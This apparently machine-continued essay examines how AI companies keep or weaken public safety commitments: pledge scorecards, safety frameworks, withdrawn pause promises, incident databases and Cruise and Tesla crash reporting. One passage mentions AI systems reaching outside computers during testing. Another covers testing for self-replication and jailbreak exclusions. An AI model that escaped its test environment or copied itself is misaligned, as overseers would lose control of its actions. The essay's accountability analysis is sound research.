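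The average for labelling is misleadingly high, because half of the companies had no models that produce audio or images and received full marks by default. The average for weight security was low, and eleven companies are listed as scoring zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. But the appendix gives Palantir full marks by default, because it doesn't develop frontier models. Counted that way, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23 per cent, still the lowest of the eight averages.

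The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for everyone else. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, but that is only about a fifth of the gap. The members are mostly famous companies with a lot of reputation to lose, which might explain the difference. They may also have more staff to write documents, or the White House may have asked for things that the leading companies were already doing.

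Wang and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they scored the companies only once, after the pledges. The auditors of facial-analysis software tested the same products twice, so they could at least show that something had changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. They also want commitments to include criteria for fulfilling them and to fit each company's business.

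### How silence becomes a zero

IBM's score on insider threats illustrates the method. The White House text asks for a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing when an employee tries to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues searched IBM's public documents for evidence that it had one for Granite, its family of AI models. They learned that IBM sells related security services to clients, but found no clear statement that it uses them when training Granite, so they gave it a zero.

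IBM may well have such a system, but a company that left its weights on an open server and didn't disclose it would have received the same score. Apart from Palantir, which received default marks, Anthropic was the only company that earned the point, because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme.

The scores therefore measure what companies disclose, which can differ considerably from what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that most of the commitments did not oblige anyone to publish evidence and that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. They answer that it is fair to judge the companies on public evidence because these were prominent public promises, made by companies that profess to support transparency. Any company can raise its score by publishing more. Each weight-security indicator was met by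 at least one company, which suggests to them that the others could disclose more without endangering themselves.

This is a good argument for demanding disclosure, but a zero is still not evidence of a broken promise. That makes it harder to embarrass a company. An audience can reasonably be unmoved to hear that IBM has not said whether it watches for thieves, which is a much weaker accusation than saying it does not watch for them.

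A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report faults covered problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them, citing an OpenAI page from 2023. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, cites the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that the scheme excluded them.

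Vague wording makes a breach even harder to prove. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting faults but excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the promise was so vague that even a scheme with many such gaps would count.

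The commitments specifically name self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something red-teamers should look for. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for it specifically, but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor. Meta did not deny the omission or apologise for it, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether the hacking tests were an adequate substitute.

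### Who published a safety framework

The central Seoul promise is much easier to check, since a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. By the time the Paris summit opened, nine of the 16 original signatories had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42. Elon Musk's company xAI had published a draft. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published in the first ten days of February 2025. The timing is fairly strong evidence that a public deadline can get companies to act even without a penalty, although in this case they only had to write a document, which takes little effort.

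Four more companies joined the commitments just before the summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. These were the nine, xAI, Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories that had published nothing suitable by the deadline still had not done so ten months later.

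The other eight are 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the same 12 companies with frameworks. It also notes that IBM has summarised its existing practices and that Samsung has a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026) still used the December 2025 count and described all eight as having failed to honour their commitment.

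Publishing a framework is also only part of what the companies promised. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of the pledge. METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks points the same way. The Seoul text asks for risk thresholds and for a willingness to halt both deployment and development. Only six of the frameworks contained all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. (Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026.)

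It is harder to know whether a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tried to assess this in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). It lists the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", but the rating rests on the companies' own answers to a survey. For Google and Meta, it lists the extent of implementation as unclear. A company that describes itself generously could therefore look better than one that says nothing.

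### Late documents from xAI and Google

The draft that xAI published in February 2025 applied only to unspecified future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May, but missed that deadline. The Midas Project drew attention to the lapse, and xAI offered no public explanation. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which made it more than three months late.

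Google had a framework, but critics accused it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the safety information it had promised. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 with no safety report. It replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short report on 16 April, which critics called thin, and a fuller one later that month. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

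The wording left Google room to dispute the criticism. Signatories promised to tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them, but the text sets no date and doesn't mention experimental releases. The critics had the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose, because a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, whatever the company calls the release. But they could not point to a deadline that Google had missed. xAI had missed one, and it didn't respond to the criticism.

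Neither response was openly shameless. Google disputed that there was a breach, while xAI kept quiet and eventually produced the document.

### Criticism or approaching law

Both companies eventually published, but they faced legal pressure as well as criticism. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

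Criticism explains Google's report better than the laws do. Google published it in April 2025, months before either law applied. That was also sooner than its first reply required, since Google didn't declare the model generally available until June. Google may have been planning to publish then anyway, but the complaints probably made it act sooner.

The timing of xAI's framework fits the European law better than it fits public criticism. Criticism in February and May had no visible effect, and the framework appeared 18 days after the European duties began. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and its safety chapter calls for such a framework. SB 53 is a less likely cause because it was still a bill in August, though xAI could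 anticipate it. The timing is not conclusive, because xAI also drew new criticism in July, when it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report.

Later revisions also cluster around legal dates. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions. All five had published at least a draft before either law applied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, starting with Anthropic in September 2023, so the Seoul deadline cannot explain those. Most likely, the deadline prompted companies without a framework, such as Amazon and Meta, to publish one, and the approaching laws then prompted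 fuller versions. Meta refused to sign the European code, but the Act still binds it, and companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

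## The AI Safety Index and the withdrawn promises to pause

The public can't tell from a count of published frameworks, like METR's, whether the frameworks are any good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge quality by having outside experts give the leading AI companies letter grades. In the July 2026 edition, the fourth since late 2024, no company got higher than a C+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The companies published these changes themselves, so there was no hidden breach to expose.

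### How the experts grade

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey.

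Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, from A+ (worth 4.3) down to F (worth 0). A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Reviewers had written descriptions of what an A or a D should mean, but they decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D.

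The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. It did not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish anything about it. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House pledges, although expert reviewers can mark down a document for being vague.

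The institute that publishes the index also campaigns on AI, and Axios pointed out that its panel includes several prominent advocates who are worried about advanced AI. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Both belong to a domain with ten indicators. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, these two would make up about a thirtieth of the overall score. That is too little to explain the large gaps between companies, but a company with a bad grade could still object to them.

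### Four editions of grades

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 |
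| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 |

Most grades rose until winter 2025. In the latest edition, only Meta's rose and four companies' grades fell. Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the report lists its grade as C+, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta climbed partly because both of the companies it overtook got worse grades than in the winter. But Meta had also published a longer framework in April 2026, and it answered the survey. Reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and America could explain the framework at least as well as a wish for better grades.

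xAI's fall has several possible causes too. It did not answer the survey, and it had not updated its framework since August 2025. The institute had also added an indicator on major safety incidents, just after xAI's chatbot Grok had been at the centre of one.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said there was little interest at first but more than half of the companies had now taken part, which "shows that they care". Tegmark has an obvious reason to think so, and Axios reports no example of a decision that changed. Participation has also not grown lately. Five of the nine companies answered this time, compared with five of eight for the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

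The index's effect on disclosure is the easiest to trace. Google DeepMind shared its internal whistleblowing policy through the survey, and the institute publishes the survey responses. Companies apparently will spend staff time explaining themselves to a critic, which suggests that someone there cares about the grade. There is no good evidence so far that a company has changed how it builds or releases a model because of its grade.

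### Silence, dismissal and disagreement

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the latest survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. A company's failure to answer is hard to interpret, especially for Chinese companies, which make fewer voluntary promises and take more of their direction from regulators. Z.ai's answers show that a Chinese company can take part if it wants to.

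xAI was more expressive with the press. When journalists asked about an earlier edition, it sent what appeared to be an automated reply: "Legacy Media Lies". The reply disputes no particular finding and admits none, so it is closer to contempt for journalists than to an open acceptance of the facts. It is also a poor guide to how the company regarded the index, because xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition. Its later failure to answer is better evidence of indifference, though it may simply have lost the people who used to fill in the form.

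Mistral, a French company, disagreed with the standard and told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on those companies' power.

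Part of this objection is fair. One indicator asks whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases its weights can hardly prevent this. But much of what the index measures has nothing to do with open weights. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy, or the safety framework it promised at Seoul, without closing its models. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and each scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

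A company that sincerely rejects a standard should follow its own standard even when that is against its interests. Mistral's principle that the customer is responsible costs it money, since anyone can use its open models without paying. But the principle also benefits Mistral by leaving it with less to test and less to answer for. A watchdog could still get further with Mistral than with a company that sends automated insults, by dropping the indicators that open models cannot satisfy and seeing how Mistral responds to the rest.

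### Four weakened promises

Keeping a promise to pause would hurt a company more than keeping any other part of its safety framework. According to the institute's comparison of old and new texts, all four leading American developers have moved away from their promises to pause.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
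| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level until it has specified safeguards, but it may adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "would put on hold" deployment or development | First "may involve" a hold, then no commitment |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level | "Develop with mitigations" |

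These changes differ in size. OpenAI still provides for a halt and says it would loosen its requirements only if doing so did not raise the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly admitted the change, and its safeguards remained stronger than the rival's. Meta replaced its only firm commitment to stop. The meaning of Google's text is open to some dispute, because METR's December 2025 comparison still listed Google among the companies willing to halt development.

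The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. Russell said in a comment on the institute's web page that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the four texts, which all still describe safeguards the companies intend to apply.

### Anthropic's version 3

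Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used if-then rules. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. In the first version, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the required level. It later described the policy as a public promise to build or release potentially catastrophic models only with measures that kept the risk acceptable.

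Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, known as level 3. Some of the tougher measures for later models, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic will delay development as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has that freedom without a policy, and the clarification doesn't commit Anthropic to using it.

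In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- It had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, yet the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Slower studies finish only after more powerful models have arrived.
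- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have triggered burdensome safeguards or a pause.

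Anthropic and its critics disagree about what the company promised. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes earlier policy wording in which the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause. A footnote had always allowed exceptions, though in the first version only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for that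 impression.

Some readers thought this conceded too little. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. The most basic objection was that a commitment the company can change at any time isn't a commitment. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that voluntary pauses were never the main point.

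This answer explains why Anthropic would want to publish a promise, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on that promise. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and losing ground to competitors is the most predictable harm. If competition is a good enough reason to withdraw the pledge, outsiders should have given the pledge little weight from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now draw this conclusion about every laboratory's safety commitments.

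Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, were more forgiving. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is really the obstacle.

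### What is left to expose

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that its own staff consider too dangerous, and goes ahead because a rival is close behind. Under the earlier policy, a watchdog could have compared the company's conduct with its promise, and Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception in the policy's footnote and defend it in public. Under version 3, it would publish a report on the risk and explain why it was proceeding. A critic could argue that the decision was wrong, but could not accuse the company of breaking its word. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke a much weaker reaction than a broken promise to pause.

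The timing also helped the company. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, when the danger was still hypothetical, so it was criticized once for a change of wording rather than later over a particular model that frightened people. Its grade was C+ both before and after the change. Reviewers wrote harshly about the retreat, but Anthropic's B- for safety frameworks was still the highest of the nine companies.

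Watchdogs have no easy way to respond. If they punish an open revision as severely as a secret breach, companies have less reason to be open, but if they are lenient, a company can escape any promise by editing it before breaking it. The institute kept the old texts and printed the changes, which was the most useful response available. The four companies' Seoul pledge to halt in the extreme case also still stands, and critics can cite it whatever the frameworks now contain. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a breach would be hard to prove.

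Anthropic gave reasons and took on new duties, so it did not behave like a shameless actor here. Most of these duties rely on embarrassment. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund quote its statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal, a better method of finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had succeeded. It has promised an annual outside review, but only of whether it followed its main procedures.

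In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other leading companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first. But on 30 November Anthropic acted alone when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

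The institute had urged Anthropic in July to restore its promise to pause, and nine months of criticism may have made a delay more attractive. Amodei presented the delay as a response to the pace of AI development and proposed legislation alongside it, so the criticism was at most one cause among several. The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it would never slow down. But it covers only one model, and Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

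## Incident records: AI databases and self-driving car crashes

Incident records document events, whether or not the company involved had made a promise clear enough for critics to accuse it of breaking. Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries.

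### From event to entry

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and its editors decide whether to accept it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and at least one adequate source. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't, because the safeguard worked.

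In one of the guide's examples, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors in a New York bankruptcy case. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, there would normally have been no incident. In such cases, an editor first checks that the database doesn't already cover the event, then saves the source document as a report. Next, the editor creates an incident entry with a cautious title and a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, and dates it by the court filing rather than the news story. Editors add later articles, sanctions or apologies to the same entry.

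The entry also lists the law firm as the alleged deployer, and the court and the parties to the case among those allegedly harmed. Editors name the developer of the AI tool only if a source identifies it, and they may not guess from a tool's popularity or a law firm's list of clients. An entry can therefore name the user of a system and omit its maker. When an entry does name a company, it records only an accusation.

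The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models made by OpenAI classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or irrelevant. OpenAI's models therefore help decide which stories about OpenAI count. The sizes below come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

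| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, mostly news articles | News articles |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Harm that nearly happened | Counts as an incident | Counts as a hazard if harm was plausible |
| Size, April 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged those that described the same event or duplicated an entry in one of two other databases, which left 6,129 incidents. The OECD's larger total therefore doesn't mean that it has found six times as many failures.

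Both collections depend on the press. Atherton and McGregor warn that they are likely to overrepresent English-language stories, rich countries and famous companies, and may never include harms inside private organisations. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some kinds of harm receive a declining share of coverage, so a falling count may only mean that journalists are less interested in the topic. A company may also have many entries because it is famous or has many products, and Atherton and McGregor advise against treating such counts as safety rates.

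### Learning from failure or assigning blame

The founders of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation. According to the database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, after decades of studying what went wrong. The founders wanted engineers and product managers to look up past failures before building something similar.

To learn from a failure, engineers need to know how the system was configured, what it did at each step and which warnings people missed. Critics who want to put pressure on the company responsible need its name and a description of the harm. News stories are much better at supplying what critics need. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim for this reason. They mention one study that did extract 24 detailed sources of risk from public reports on the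 first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. But official investigators had published their findings on that crash, which they rarely do for other AI failures.

Aviation gets some of its details because US law requires airlines to report accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates in public. It gets others by not blaming the people who report them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots.

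The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to bring cases, except over accidents and crimes. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

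Pilots gain some protection by reporting their mistakes, but a company that explains its failure to a database that names companies gives its critics better material for criticism. The AI Incident Database has invited official responses since 2023, but as of March 2025 only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had any response, and most of those were not official. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI also has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which journalists seldom hear about.

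Deleting the names would be a poor solution, because customers couldn't tell which companies to be wary of, and no one could see that one company keeps repeating a mistake. The FAA's offer would also be hard to copy. It appeals to pilots because the FAA could otherwise punish them, but AI developers face few penalties that a regulator could waive.

A confidential channel alongside the public record seems more promising. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports with an agency to investigate incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection of failures by AI agents, attempts a compromise by allowing records to name vendors but listing vendor league tables among the unsupported uses in its documentation. That may reassure some companies, though a journalist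 could still compile a league table from the records.

Companies can also learn from each other without a formal system. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI systems had reached outside computers during testing, and one company's disclosure led the other to search its own records.

### Whether entries change conduct

Sidhu and colleagues write that public databases put pressure on AI providers to monitor their systems well, but there is little evidence for this. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses, but 97 per cent of these did not meet the database's own definition. Many recorded what victims or legislators had done. Others quoted what a company had told a journalist, often that the user or another firm was to blame.

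Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer. Microsoft wrote about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, a robot maker about a security robot that had collided with a toddler, and Google about its Gemini chatbot's pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The statements promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. The Tay and security-robot incidents date from 2016, before the database existed, so an entry can't have prompted those responses.

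Naming a responsible company did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up almost 45 per cent of the total, but only 33 per cent of those with responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes.

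Entry 597 covers fake nude images of female students that circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, the principal promised to raise awareness, the police investigated and people called for new laws. These were reactions to the images and the news about them, and none came from the developer, whom the entry doesn't identify.

Allmendinger and colleagues looked for changes in company filings after 1,901 incidents. They found only 23 cases, about 1 per cent, in which a company revised its warning to investors to refer to the particular product, technology or harm. Filings are an indirect measure, since a company can fix a product without rewriting its risk warnings. The researchers do mention some real changes, which they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and Meta shut down face recognition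 on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

None of this research identifies a developer that changed its conduct because of a database entry rather than the event itself or the news about it. Such an effect would be hard to detect, and it is probably small, because the entry usually appears after press coverage has already exposed the company. In the earlier model, the entry barely raises p. It might still help a regulator or litigant who later looks for a pattern.

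Compulsory records are more likely to reveal something new. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Cruise and Tesla both kept details of such crashes from the public, with very different results.

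### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists about the other driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. Its first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

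Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". The firm found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the playback and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. It blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

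By then Cruise had recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive had resigned. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise.

Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Cruise might have failed anyway. But a human driver had caused the first impact, and if Cruise had given a candid account on the first day, it would have had a safety problem to fix but no false report to answer for.

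### Tesla and the confidential narratives

Tesla reports its crashes to NHTSA but asks the agency to withhold the most informative parts from the public. The redacted fields include the account of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was designed for the road where the crash happened. In a related submission in November 2025, Tesla argued that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Drive reports that Tesla's lawyers had earlier told a court that rivals could use crash data to "assess the efficacy" of its technology.

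The Washington Post had sued to obtain the records. A federal judge mostly sided with Tesla and NHTSA, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge held that the narratives and software versions were confidential but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the road information would cause harm.

Tesla has changed its practice for robotaxis, which it launched in Austin in June 2025. After about eight months it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and it was the only robotaxi operator to redact every narrative. Fortune (2026) had little more than the count to go on when it reported that the cars crashed at eight times the human rate. Dan O'Dowd, who runs a group critical of Tesla's software, told the magazine that the company was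 "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is".

In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 of the narratives it had filed by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the details. In eight cases, another road user had run into the Tesla. In eight more, the Tesla had hit an object or a parked vehicle, twice while a remote human operator was driving it. The last involved a dog. The secrecy had probably made Tesla's record look worse than it was. Tesla may have published the narratives because of a year of criticism, or because it noticed that the details were mostly in its favour. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla's newer robotaxi reports still included narratives in July.

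Tesla's reports of crashes involving driver assistance, the technology in its ordinary cars, remain redacted. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the industry's reports of such crashes, nearly 4,000 in all, though its customers probably also drive the most miles with these systems. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* calculates that Tesla redacts 99.9 per cent of the narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

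Electrek, which has campaigned against the redactions, uses the remaining details, such as the town, time and speed, to match reports to fatal crashes in the local news. By 15 October 2026 it had matched nine crashes, and public accounts had not linked any of them to driver assistance. In two of the crashes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, the car had stopped in a live traffic lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars stopped. The matches show that the system was on, but outsiders would need the redacted narratives to tell whether it caused the deaths.

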